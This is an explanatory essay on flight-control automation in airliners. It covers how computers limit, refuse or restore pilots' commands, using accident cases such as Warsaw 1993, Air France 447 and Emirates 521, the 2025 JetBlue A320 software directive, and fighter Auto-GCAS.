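On 30 October 2025 JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 from Cancún to Newark, was at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when it pitched down without a command from the crew. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) reports that one attendant ended up against the ceiling under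 her service cart.

The autopilot stayed on throughout the pitch-down, which lasted four or five seconds, and the pilots never had a chance to use any of the four means. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says, based on preliminary data, that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's fault report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause.

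Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and called for immediate action across the fleet. EASA and the FAA made the action mandatory the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify any ELAC running the newest software, version L104, before the next passenger flight. For most aircraft this meant going back to the previous version, L103+.

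About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, for about 550 of the 2,007 in the United States. Regulators were less worried about a repeat of the JetBlue event than about a worse one, in which the elevator moved far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength before any crew could override it.

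A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a memory chip. Airbus inferred that this had happened by eliminating other explanations on a test simulator, according to STCE. But Ryden and Dyer (2025) of the University of Surrey, in *Expert comment*, called the word "intense" puzzling, because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. STCE thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is the most plausible trigger. New York magazine describes a particle's journey from an exploding star, which goes further than the investigators have.

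The NTSB and EASA are more cautious. In its published account, the NTSB says only that Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". When New York magazine published its article in August 2026, the NTSB had not issued a final report.

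The kind of particle that flipped the bit matters little to a designer, because bits flip regularly in aircraft electronics and the software is supposed to catch a bad value before it moves the elevator. If Airbus is right, L104 let one through. Airbus judged the previous version safe to fly, which suggests that the update weakened a defence that crews can't replace.

### Catching bad sensors and silencing a false warning

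Boeing has also moved towards stopping false data early. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (June 2026) describes a new angle-of-attack system for the 737-10. It still has two vanes, but five software monitors check whether each one behaves as physically expected. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero once the speed builds up. A vane hit by a bird may swing to a very high value and lose its heating current. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots whether the left or the right vane is at fault.

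This does more than compare the two vanes, which shows that they disagree but not which one is wrong. It also reduces what the crew must know, since they no longer have to work through a long checklist to find the bad sensor. Boeing says its engineers searched several million 737 flight records and that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure in them. That is encouraging, but the test covered only kinds of failure that had already happened, and the Qantas algorithm would have passed a similar test in 2007.

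The other addition is a switch that turns off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Canada's regulator required the switch for the MAX's return to service, arguing that constant noise and vibration make it harder for pilots to keep flying safely. The shaker doesn't move the elevator, so it doesn't override the pilots, but a false warning they can't stop takes attention they need for other tasks. Until the switch was ready, Canada let crews pull the shaker's circuit breaker, which is slower because a pilot has to find it among many others.

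The switch is risky because a pilot could use it to silence a genuine warning. Boeing treats it as a backup for faults that the monitors miss, and a crew that can see "AOA FAIL" has much better grounds for pulling the switch than the Lion Air crew would have had.

Boeing expected certification of the 737-10 in 2026 and deliveries from 2027. The law also requires both features on the rest of the MAX fleet. According to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, new aircraft must have them starting one year after the 737-10 is certified, and older ones may not fly without them starting three years after. Boeing has to pay for the retrofit.

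## Setting the conditions under which a command is refused

The 737 MAX pilots had to stop automation that was doing something wrong. An interlock can create the opposite problem by blocking a correct command from the pilots. It blocks the whole command, like the device against pedal mix-ups in car parks and unlike a hard limit in flight. On a landing airliner, the interlock usually requires the aircraft to be on the ground, and sensors can take a surprisingly long time to establish that.

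Ground spoilers and thrust reversers help an aircraft stop after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after touchdown and reduce lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' flow forwards. According to *Thrust Reversers*, a guide for flight crews, reversers have the greatest effect at high speed, so every second of delay after touchdown makes them less effective. But either device can kill everyone on board if it operates in the air.

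### The danger in the air

In July 1970, the first officer of an Air Canada DC-8 meant only to arm the ground spoilers but raised them while the aircraft was about 60 feet above the runway at Toronto. The aircraft had no interlock to block his command. It struck the runway, climbed away and broke up, killing all 109 people on board.

Reversers are at least as dangerous. On 26 May 1991, Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767, left Bangkok for Vienna. About five minutes after takeoff, an advisory light indicated a fault in the reverser system. Aviation Safety Network reports that the crew discussed it for about four and a half minutes and read in the handbook that further failures might deploy a reverser in flight. The left reverser then deployed during the climb. The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 767-300ER*, explains that at high speed and high power the reversed flow disrupted the air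 over the wing. The aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board.

Regulators had certified the 767 on the understanding that it could keep flying with a reverser in any position. According to *B763, en-route, North West Thailand, 1991*, a summary of the case, the pilots would have needed to apply full aileron and rudder within 4 to 6 seconds, and nobody had trained them to do this.

The Lauda Air pilots had not asked for reverse thrust, so an interlock that only checked their commands would not have saved them. The accident does show how much harm a wrongly deployed reverser can do. Boeing later added an extra lock, the sync-lock, to keep a fault from extending the reversers.

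The harm a command can do varies between aircraft. In *ANA 787 Engines shutdown during landing*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, one contributor recalls that crews of the Trident, a British jet of the 1960s, normally selected idle reverse just before touchdown. A designer therefore has to work out the harm for each aircraft and can't copy a rule from another.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had heard reports of windshear and added about 20 knots to their approach speed, which Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had also shifted, and at touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

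The A320's computers allowed each braking device to work only under these conditions:

| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, which took at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning at more than 80 percent of a computed reference speed |

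The flight recorder gives the sequence, with seconds counted from the first touch.

- **0:** The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at 170 knots over the ground. The pilot was banking slightly to the right against the crosswind.
- **4:** With the nose wheel also down, the crew pulled the reverse levers to full. The pilot had already tried the brakes. Nothing worked.
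- **9:** The left strut finally compressed, 1,525 metres along the runway. The aircraft was still doing 154 knots.
- **11:** The spoilers were fully up.
- **13:** The wheel brakes began to work, and a second later the reversers reached full power.
- **31:** The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots. Three seconds later it hit an embankment and caught fire. The pilot in the right-hand seat and a passenger died.

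According to an analysis published by the University of Bielefeld, the sensors registered no landing for two reasons. At the higher speed, the wings were still carrying most of the weight, so the struts had little load on them. The lightly loaded tyres also skimmed over the water on the runway (aquaplaning) and didn't spin up.

A rough calculation supports this. The aircraft weighed about 58.9 tonnes, so the two struts needed 12.6 tonnes between them, or 21 percent of the total. Since lift varies with the square of the airspeed, wings that carried the whole weight at the touchdown speed of 151.5 knots would have shed 21 percent of it at

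151.5 · √(1 − 12.6 / 58.9) ≈ 134 knots

The left strut registered at 136. The calculation leaves out the lowering of the nose, which also reduces lift, so the close match is partly luck.

Investigators mainly blamed the crew, who continued a long, fast landing when they could still have gone around. They also found that the design had contributed and that the crew had no way to override the lock-out. The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much the delay mattered. From second 9 to the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of 1.92 m/s². If the same deceleration had begun at the first touch, at 87.5 m/s, the aircraft would have needed

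87.5² / (2 · 1.92) ≈ 1,990 metres

and would have stopped about 40 metres before the end. So the crew's choices had used up nearly all the runway they could spare, and the interlock used up the rest.

A designer who wants to avoid another Warsaw without inviting another Toronto can work in this order:

1. List the harm from accepting a wrong command and the harm from refusing a right one, and use both to set the threshold.
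2. Test the sensors at the edge of the condition, where some indicate "ground" and others "air", or one sensor flickers between them.
3. Decide whether the crew may force the command.
4. Make sure that the crew know when the interlock has blocked it.

### Moving the threshold

After the accident, Airbus lowered the load required on each strut, to about 2 tonnes by most accounts. On the same estimate of lift, the Warsaw struts would have reached that load at 146 knots, about 4 seconds after the first touch instead of 9, assuming the left wheels were on the runway by then. But the aircraft would still have run off the end at about 50 knots.

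Lowering the threshold also has a price, which an illustrative example can show. Suppose that one second after a normal touchdown the load on the lighter strut averages 12 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that in one landing in 1,000 the aircraft only brushes the runway and floats up again, with an average load of 1 tonne and a standard deviation of 1.5. Spoilers that rose during such a brush would drop the aircraft back onto the runway. For a threshold of T tonnes, a million landings would produce about

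real landings refused = 1,000,000 · Φ((T − 12) / 3)

brushes accepted = 1,000 · Φ((1 − T) / 1.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its average.

| Threshold per strut | Real landings refused at that moment | Brushes accepted as landings |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 tonnes | 28,700 | 0.2 |
| 4 tonnes | 3,800 | 23 |
| 2 tonnes | 430 | 250 |

Lowering the threshold from 6.3 to 4 tonnes avoids about 24,900 refusals and adds 23 wrong acceptances, which is worthwhile unless a wrong acceptance is more than about 1,100 times as harmful as a refusal. Lowering it further to 2 tonnes avoids another 3,400 refusals but adds 230 wrong acceptances, which is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is less than about 15 times as harmful. Of the three thresholds, 4 tonnes is therefore best if a wrong acceptance is 100 times as harmful as a refusal, and 6.3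 tonnes is best if it is 5,000 times as harmful.

The ratio between the harm of a wrong refusal and the harm of a wrong acceptance varies with the situation, which is the weak point of any calculation based on it. A second's delay makes almost no difference on a long, dry runway, but at Warsaw it used up more than 80 metres. Wrongly accepting a command two feet above the runway means a hard landing, while the same mistake in a climb could kill everyone on board.

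A second sensor can improve on any single threshold. If either of two sensors can satisfy the interlock, it refuses a real landing only when both miss it. Two independent sensors that each miss one landing in 100 would together miss one in 10,000, although their rates of wrong acceptance would roughly add. The A320's spoilers accepted either strut load or wheel speed, but this didn't help at Warsaw because the two weren't independent. The aircraft's excess speed kept load off the struts, and without that load the wheels aquaplaned.

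Height above the runway doesn't depend on lift or water. The PPRuNe thread describes the Boeing 787's reverser logic, which accepts readings of 5 feet or less from two radio altimeters after a delay of 0.3 seconds. That would probably have released the reversers at Warsaw almost immediately. But another contributor warns that heavy weather can cause false radio altimeter readings, and an FAA-cited review of the 787's pair found that they disagreed or lost their output unusually often.

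### Testing at the edge

On 29 December 2010, American Airlines Flight 2253, a Boeing 757, landed normally at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on a snowy runway 6,300 feet long. The crew knew that the last third was slippery, so the first officer pulled the reverse levers straight away. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun, American Airlines Flight 2253* (2012), the reversers began to extend about a second after touchdown. At almost the same moment, the signal from the landing gear switched from "ground" to "air" for half a second, probably because the wheels had briefly unloaded.

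Normally the reversers continue deploying when the "ground" signal returns. This time the signal flickered in the split second after they started to move but before a system that restows them activated, and the sync-locks jammed them part way. The pilots pulled the levers again, but that didn't help. They had to push the levers back to the stowed position and wait about 5 seconds, which neither they nor the airline's fleet manager knew. The reversers finally deployed 18 seconds after touchdown, apparently because one of the pilots happened to move the levers far enough forward.

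The aircraft stopped in deep snow 730 feet beyond the runway, and nobody was hurt. The fault came partly from a lock that protects against accidents like Lauda Air's. The NTSB found similar flickers in two of the aircraft's previous 13 landings, so a designer should treat a flickering signal as a normal input. The timing was rare, but a simulator could have searched for it. Testing every combination of thirty start times for the flicker, ten durations and thirty moments for the lever pull would take 9,000 runs, which a computer can easily handle.

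Such a search has to cover every system that uses the "ground" signal. On 17 January 2019, both engines of ANA Flight 985, a Boeing 787 with 118 people on board, shut down as the crew used reverse thrust after landing at Osaka. Nobody was hurt. Aviation Week's *ANA finds no engine failure in 787-8 dual shutdown* reports that the airline found nothing wrong with the engines.

The cause was apparently a protective function called Thrust Control Malfunction Accommodation (TCMA). It shuts down an engine that keeps producing high power on the ground after the pilot has pulled the lever back. In the PPRuNe thread, a contributor who had seen a detailed analysis of a similar event in 2016 gives the sequence:

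1. The aircraft floated just above the runway. The radio altimeters read under 5 feet, so the reverser logic let the crew select maximum reverse before the wheels touched.
2. The crew quickly moved the levers back to idle reverse, while the engines were still speeding up.
3. The wheels touched. TCMA relied on weight on the wheels, so only now did it become active.
4. TCMA found the levers at idle and the engines at high power. It had no record of the previous few seconds, so it couldn't tell an engine slowing down normally from one out of control. It shut down both.

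One can reasonably infer that the same thing happened at Osaka. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* mentions a Boeing bulletin warning that early use of the reversers could trigger the function. Each condition made sense by itself, but the problem came from a difference between two definitions of "on the ground". The contributor believes updated engine software has since removed the flaw.

### Letting the crew force the command

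At Warsaw, the pilots could not override the system's refusal to deploy the spoilers and reversers. The argument for refusing such commands is the DC-8 at Toronto, where a pilot's mistaken command took effect immediately. A designer could let pilots override a refusal only where a mistake would do limited harm, for example by letting them push the reverse levers through a gate when the radio altimeters read under 5 feet. If the Warsaw crew had needed two seconds to try the levers, notice the refusal and push through, they would have had reverse thrust about three seconds earlier. That would have been worth about 250 metres of runway, but only if the crew understood at once why the levers weren't working.

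Emirates Flight 521 had an override, and its crew didn't use it in time. On 3 August 2016, the Boeing 777 was landing at Dubai with 300 people on board when the commander decided to go around. He pressed the go-around switch, which normally makes the automatic throttle push the thrust levers forward. According to the GCAA's *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the Emirati aviation authority's report, the switch has no effect on the automatic throttle if either of these is true:

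- The radio altitude is under 2 feet, and at least one main gear has weight on it.
- The radio altitude has been under 2 feet for 3 seconds.

The right wheels had touched the runway about four seconds before the commander pressed the switch, and the crew hadn't noticed. Boeing designed the switch to be disabled after touchdown, presumably to keep an accidental press from adding thrust while a crew is trying to stop. The aircraft lifted off again with its engines at idle, climbed to 85 feet and sank. The commander pushed the thrust levers forward by hand about 15 seconds after pressing the switch, 3 seconds before the aircraft hit the runway. Everyone on board survived, but an explosion later killed a firefighter.

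He could have moved the levers at any time, because no gate or lock blocked them. Arabian Business' *Investigation reveals cause of 2016 Emirates plane crash in Dubai* quotes the report's explanation that the crew relied on automation and lacked training in going around from close to the runway. That explanation is fair, but the interlock's condition also looks badly chosen. AirlineRatings' *Emirates crash report suggests engine power came too late* quotes Boeing's manual, which lets crews go around after touchdown as long as they haven't selected reverse thrust. The interlock therefore disabled the switch during a manoeuvre that the manual permitted. Disabling the switch only when the crew selected reverse thrust would have matched the manual, but more accidental presses would have taken effect during the first seconds on the runway.

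An override also has to stay in effect. The FAA's 2024 order *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* required new software on the 787 after incidents in which the automatic throttle did not work properly during abandoned landings. In one, a pilot raised the thrust by hand and the throttle went back to idle.

### Telling the crew

The Emirates crew had two clues that the switch had done nothing. The display still showed the throttle mode as "IDLE", and the levers hadn't moved. Boeing's procedure also required them to check that thrust was increasing. But no alert sounded when the commander pressed the switch. The first warnings, about sinking and low airspeed, came about 3 seconds before impact, and the automatic throttle needs about 5 seconds just to move the levers from idle to go-around thrust. An immediate sound and short message would have warned the crew about 15 seconds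 earlier. Such an alert would rarely be a nuisance, since pilots seldom press that switch on the runway after landing.

At Jackson Hole, the pilots could tell that the reversers weren't working, but they didn't know why or what to do. The problem also took their attention from the spoilers, which had failed to rise because of an unrelated defect in a clutch. The captain had called out "deployed" by habit or expectation, and neither pilot looked again, although either could have raised the spoilers by hand. Boeing calculated the stopping distances for the NTSB:

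| Spoilers | Reversers | Distance from the start of the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | 3,800 feet |
| Prompt | Late | 4,500 feet |
| None | Late | 6,800 feet |

The late reversers added 700 feet to the stopping distance and the undeployed spoilers added 2,300, so the pilots worked on the smaller problem during the landing roll. The NTSB recommended an alert for spoilers that fail to deploy and guidance for crews on how to free locked reversers.

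## Planning for the loss of protection

An interlock can stop a crew from doing something they need to do. Losing a hard limit creates the opposite problem, because a command the computers would have restrained now takes full effect. Designers know this will sometimes happen, since software can't limit an angle of attack it can't measure, so they have to decide what the crew gets in place of the limit.

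### How Airbus protection steps down

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), which covers Air France Flight 447, explains how an A330 loses its protection. Three air-data units each supply an airspeed measured with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. The flight computers use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the other two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch from Normal Law to a form of Alternate Law. They also make this switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. No airliner slows down that fast, so ice has probably blocked several probes at once.

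Other faults lead to other steps:

| Control law | Typical causes | What the stick commands | What the pilot can newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No serious fault | Load factor and rate of roll | |
| Alternate 1 | Fault in the stabiliser, an elevator or one air-data unit | Load factor and rate of roll | Stall the aircraft |
| Alternate 2 | Two air-data units failed or in disagreement; both engines lost | Load factor; in roll, the control surfaces directly | Also bank past 67 degrees |
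| Direct | All primary flight computers lost | All control surfaces directly | Also pull more than 2.5 g; must trim by hand |

On an A320 in Alternate Law, lowering the landing gear switches the aircraft to Direct Law, so the pilots can lose the remaining protections during the approach.

Alternate Law is easy to mistake for Normal Law because the aircraft handles almost the same in pitch. It still trims itself and holds its flight path when the pilot lets go of the stick. A pilot slowing towards a stall in an A330 in Alternate Law doesn't get the warning of having to pull harder and harder to stay level, as in a conventional aircraft. With too little thrust, the A330 would slow down and stall without anyone touching the stick. The cockpit message "PROT LOST" is also inexact, since the load limit still works.

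The fault that removes the protection often corrupts the crew's instruments too. Like the strut and wheel sensors at Warsaw, the two failures are not independent, so a safety case that relies on the crew to take over has to assume that their instruments will be faulty.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, and the recorders give what followed, in seconds:

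- **0:** The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice.
- **11:** The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds, and mentioned Alternate Law.
- **31:** The left speed display became correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft was near 37,000 feet and still climbing.
- **46:** The stall warning came back and sounded for 54 seconds. The co-pilot flying selected full thrust and kept making nose-up inputs.
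- **97:** The captain returned. Moments later the warning stopped, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees.
- **263:** The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

The pilots could have worked out that they were losing speed even without a speed display, because an aircraft that climbs without extra thrust pays for the height with speed:

v₂² = v₁² − 2 · g · h

At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, an A330 moves through the air at about 461 knots. A climb of 2,000 feet cuts that to about 409 knots, and the displayed speed would fall from 272 to 229 knots, close to the recorded 223. In cruise, the stall warning begins only about 40 knots below normal speed, so the climb alone had used up most of the margin.

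The stall warning then misled the crew. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stops. Airbus designed the system this way to prevent false warnings, since the angle sensors need enough airflow to work. But this aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by wrongly pulling back, and the warning stopped.

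The co-pilot flying may have feared going too fast. Recordings from the accident support this explanation better than the common one, that the pilots trusted the aircraft not to stall. He reduced thrust, said he had the impression that they "have speed", and tried to extend the speed brakes. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, had also disappeared and come back with a nose-up instruction. Nobody in the cockpit said the aircraft could not stall, and BEA offers that belief only as a possible explanation. It says the co-pilot may not have taken in the change of control law and "may therefore have embraced the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall".

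The evidence about training is firmer. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, and their stall exercises had focused on low altitude and on showing how the protection works in Normal Law.

### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014 an AirAsia A320 was flying from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint in the electronics that limit rudder travel kept setting off a caution message. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the crew followed the published steps for the first three messages. The investigators inferred that somebody pulled the circuit breakers of two flight computers after the fourth message, because the flight data matched the effect of doing so. They also learned that the captain had watched an engineer reset these breakers on the ground three days before.

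The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the aircraft dropped to Alternate Law. The rudder moved about 2 degrees and the aircraft rolled to 54 degrees of bank before the co-pilot reacted, nine seconds later. He then pulled back and held the stick there. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board. The captain had told him to "pull down", which could mean either direction.

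Here the crew removed the protection themselves, apparently without meaning to. The air-data sensors had not failed, but that was not enough for two startled pilots in a steep bank.

The documents show that the people who trained the two pilots relied on protection, though the recordings don't show whether either pilot expected the computers to prevent a stall. Airbus's training manual stated that fly-by-wire and its control laws removed the need to train upset recovery on protected aircraft, so the pilots had not done such training on the A320. This is much better evidence of reliance than anything in the Air France recordings, but it concerns a manufacturer, an airline and a regulator rather than the pilots.

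### XL Airways 888T

On 27 November 2008, the crew of XL Airways Germany Flight 888T flew an A320 near Perpignan, France, to check it before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. To test the angle-of-attack protection, they slowed down at about 3,000 feet, far too low to do this safely, and waited for the computers to stop the angle from rising.

Water had entered two of the three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft some days earlier. It froze during the flight and jammed both vanes at nearly the same angle. The computers used the two matching readings, so the protection did not trigger when it was needed. The display still indicated Normal Law, and the crew had no message that the protection was gone. Six years later, the computers on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao also used matching readings from two frozen vanes, which triggered a protection when it was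 not needed.

The stall warning sounded at 99 knots and the captain applied full thrust. By then the automatic trim had tilted the stabiliser about 11 degrees nose-up. The computers switched to Direct Law, in which the pilot must trim the aircraft by turning the trim wheel. The nose rose to 57 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died.

There is direct evidence that the crew relied on the protection, because they kept slowing past the speeds at which their test programme indicated it should act. Those speeds could have told them when to stop. Anyone who tests a limit can work out beforehand where it should take effect, and stop if it hasn't. The investigators could only infer why the pilots didn't, though they had improvised the test late in the flight.

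### Asiana 214

A crew can lose protection they expect even when nothing on the aircraft has failed. On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 with 307 people on board was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was new to the 777. At about 1,600 feet he selected flight level change mode, and the aircraft began to climb towards the altitude set for a missed approach. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle.

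In that combination, the automatic throttle goes into "HOLD", where it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and no longer controls the speed. The 777's automatic throttle can engage by itself when the aircraft gets too slow, but not from HOLD. The speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. The crew called for a go-around seconds before the tail struck the seawall. Three passengers died.

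The pilot told the NTSB that he had believed the throttle would maintain the speed. Investigators had no such testimony about what the Air France or AirAsia crews expected, but he gave his account after a crash and had an interest in how it sounded. The NTSB thought expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation had each probably contributed to the failure of all three pilots in the cockpit to watch the speed, but it couldn't separate their effects.

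During certification of the 787, which has similar logic, an FAA test pilot had objected that the throttle doesn't wake up from HOLD, and Boeing added a note to the 787's manual. The throttle worked as Boeing intended in both aircraft, so there was no fault to trigger a message warning the crew that the throttle would not protect them.

### Air France 296 at Habsheim

Airbus also disables one protection, alpha floor, on the A320 below 100 feet. Alpha floor automatically applies full thrust at high angles of attack, and it could otherwise do so just as the crew was trying to land.

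On 26 June 1988 Air France flew a new A320 with 136 people on board past an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France. The captain planned to pass at 100 feet, slowly and with the nose high, but came down to about 30 feet with the engines at idle. He called for full power about five seconds before the aircraft reached the trees at the end of the field. Engines take several seconds to build up power from idle, and the aircraft sank into the forest. Three passengers died.

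At Habsheim, the captain planned to keep alpha floor from adding power and to leave the thrust to his first officer, so the crew were not let down by a computer they trusted to add power, as people often claim. The plan did rely on stall protection, which kept the aircraft from stalling even with the stick held back. But the aircraft was already close to its maximum lift, and stall protection can't provide more lift than the wing can produce.

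The French commission of inquiry conjectured that training could have made the pilots feel safer by stressing the protections so much, without stressing enough that the limit still exists. The captain rejected the commission's account and maintained that the engines had responded too slowly.

### The argument that the crews lacked practice

Defenders of hard limits reply that these crews flew badly because they seldom flew by hand, and that protection had little to do with it. Pilots of conventional aircraft make the same mistakes. In February 2009, near Buffalo, New York, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop that had no hard limit for him to rely on responded to a stall warning by pulling back, even as a device pushed his control column forward. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

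After the crash of Asiana Flight 214, the NTSB found that the airline's policy encouraged full use of automation and discouraged manual flying. It thought that with more hand-flying in the 777, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. Pilots also get little manual practice at cruising altitude, where the rules for closely spaced traffic require an automatic system to hold the plane's altitude.

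The BEA also reviewed earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews also tended to regard the stall warning as spurious, and they often didn't apply the procedure for unreliable speed, but they stayed close to their flight path. Distrust of the warning therefore can't by itself explain why Air France 447 crashed. That flight differed in the pilot's long pull on the stick, which looks more like a failure of handling.

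The reply is weaker as a defence of the design. Protection gave Airbus and the airlines a reason to drop the training, as the A320 manual shows, so the lack of practice partly results from relying on protection. The reply also doesn't cover the XL Airways crew, whose main mistake was to wait for a protection that had already failed. Still, the two explanations call for different remedies, because a clearer display would help a crew that falsely believes it has protection, but a crew that knows it has none needs the skill to fly without it.

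### Keeping more protection after a failure

Since 2020, Airbus has been adding protections to Alternate Law through updates that also let the autopilot on the A320 and A330 stay on through some sensor failures, as the A350's does. Fewer crews should end up in the position of the Air France co-pilots, but those that do will face a rarer and stranger failure, with even less experience of flying through one.

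A backup speed display, available since 2021, deals with the bad instruments. The lift equation, rearranged for an aircraft of weight W at load factor n, gives

V = √(2 · n · W / (ρ · S · C_L))

The angle of attack indicates the lift coefficient, so the computers can estimate the speed without a pitot probe. One degree of angle corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise and about 5 on approach, so a half-degree sensor error makes the estimate wrong by about 12 knots in cruise but only 2 or 3 on approach. The method would have suited Air France 447 but would not have helped XL Airways, whose angle sensors froze.

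BEA recommended that EASA review how stall warnings behave at very low measured speeds. On the forum PPRuNe, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discussed whether regulators had already dealt with this. One of them quoted a European certification requirement that a stall warning, once started, must continue until the angle of attack has fallen to about the angle at which the warning began. If an aircraft met this requirement, its stall warning could not go silent in a deep stall.

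Since March 2019 American airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and upsets, and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. European rules have required upset training since 2016. These exercises address what the Air France and AirAsia crews had missed, but simulators can't easily reproduce the surprise because trainees usually know which failure is coming. BEA had already identified this weakness in the Air France sessions.

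### The 2026 inquiry into 737 MAX guidance

In September 2026 the question of what crews get back, and when, came up again. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that automated flight guidance could disengage during an aborted landing. As AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX* describes it, the fault appears in this order:

1. The crew flies a precision approach and then goes around.
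2. They change the route programmed into the flight management computer.
3. Vertical navigation, the mode that follows the programmed heights and speeds, may drop out, and the aircraft goes to a simpler mode.
4. The crew now has to keep to those heights and speeds themselves.

An airline reported the bug to Boeing in November 2024. Boeing decided in February 2025 that it wasn't a safety issue, then opened a formal review after hearing more from operators. Southwest and United told Boeing they would not accept new aircraft with the affected software. According to *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026), the bug was one of many that had kept American airlines from updating.

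On 2 October an FAA panel found no safety concern, reasoning that pilots keep full control and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous" (Brooks, 2026, *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software*). The finding allowed certification of the 737-10 to continue (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*).

The FAA's first reason is about authority and its second is about information. Both arguably held at San Francisco in 2013, where the pilots could have pushed the thrust levers forward at any moment and the display read "HOLD". So together they don't guarantee that a busy crew will notice the loss of protection. The FAA's conclusion is still defensible, because a missed height or speed restriction is usually less dangerous than an idle engine close to the ground, and the simpler modes still give guidance.

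The Daily Chronicle's *Boeing’s 737 MAX software issue not a safety risk, but concerns linger* (2026) reports that some in the industry still worry about the added workload in the minutes before a second attempt at landing. Boeing is preparing a procedure with airlines for restoring the guidance, according to The Jakarta Post's *US regulator finds Boeing 737 MAX software bug 'not a safety concern'* (2026). In September, Boeing expected the permanent software change in 2028 and was trying to bring it forward.

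## Letting automation take over from a person who cannot act

The crews who lost their protection could all still move the controls, but a pilot who has fainted can't. The automation then has no command to override. In the model for cars, this was the simpler case, but detecting that the person can't act is hard.

People rarely collapse at the controls, so even a good detector will mostly take over from people who are fine. Suppose a pilot loses consciousness once in a million flying hours, and a detector catches every such case but also mistakes an alert pilot for an unconscious one once in 100,000 hours. In a million hours, the system takes control 11 times, and in 10 of those the pilot is alert. Pilots who can switch such a system off probably will, and then it can't take over when a pilot does lose consciousness.

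A designer can try to make mistaken takeovers harmless. Another option is to have the automation assess the danger rather than whether the person can act, as the US Air Force does in its fighter jets.

### A jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on something else. *Auto GCAS*, manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who was unconscious.

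The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in F-16s since 2014, works like this:

1. The computers locate the jet by GPS on a stored map of terrain heights.
2. They keep predicting the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now.
3. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot, move towards each other as a collision gets closer.
4. When the predicted recovery would only just clear the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
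5. Once the jet is on a safe path, the pilot has control again.

The pilot can override the manoeuvre, and can also switch the system off beforehand.

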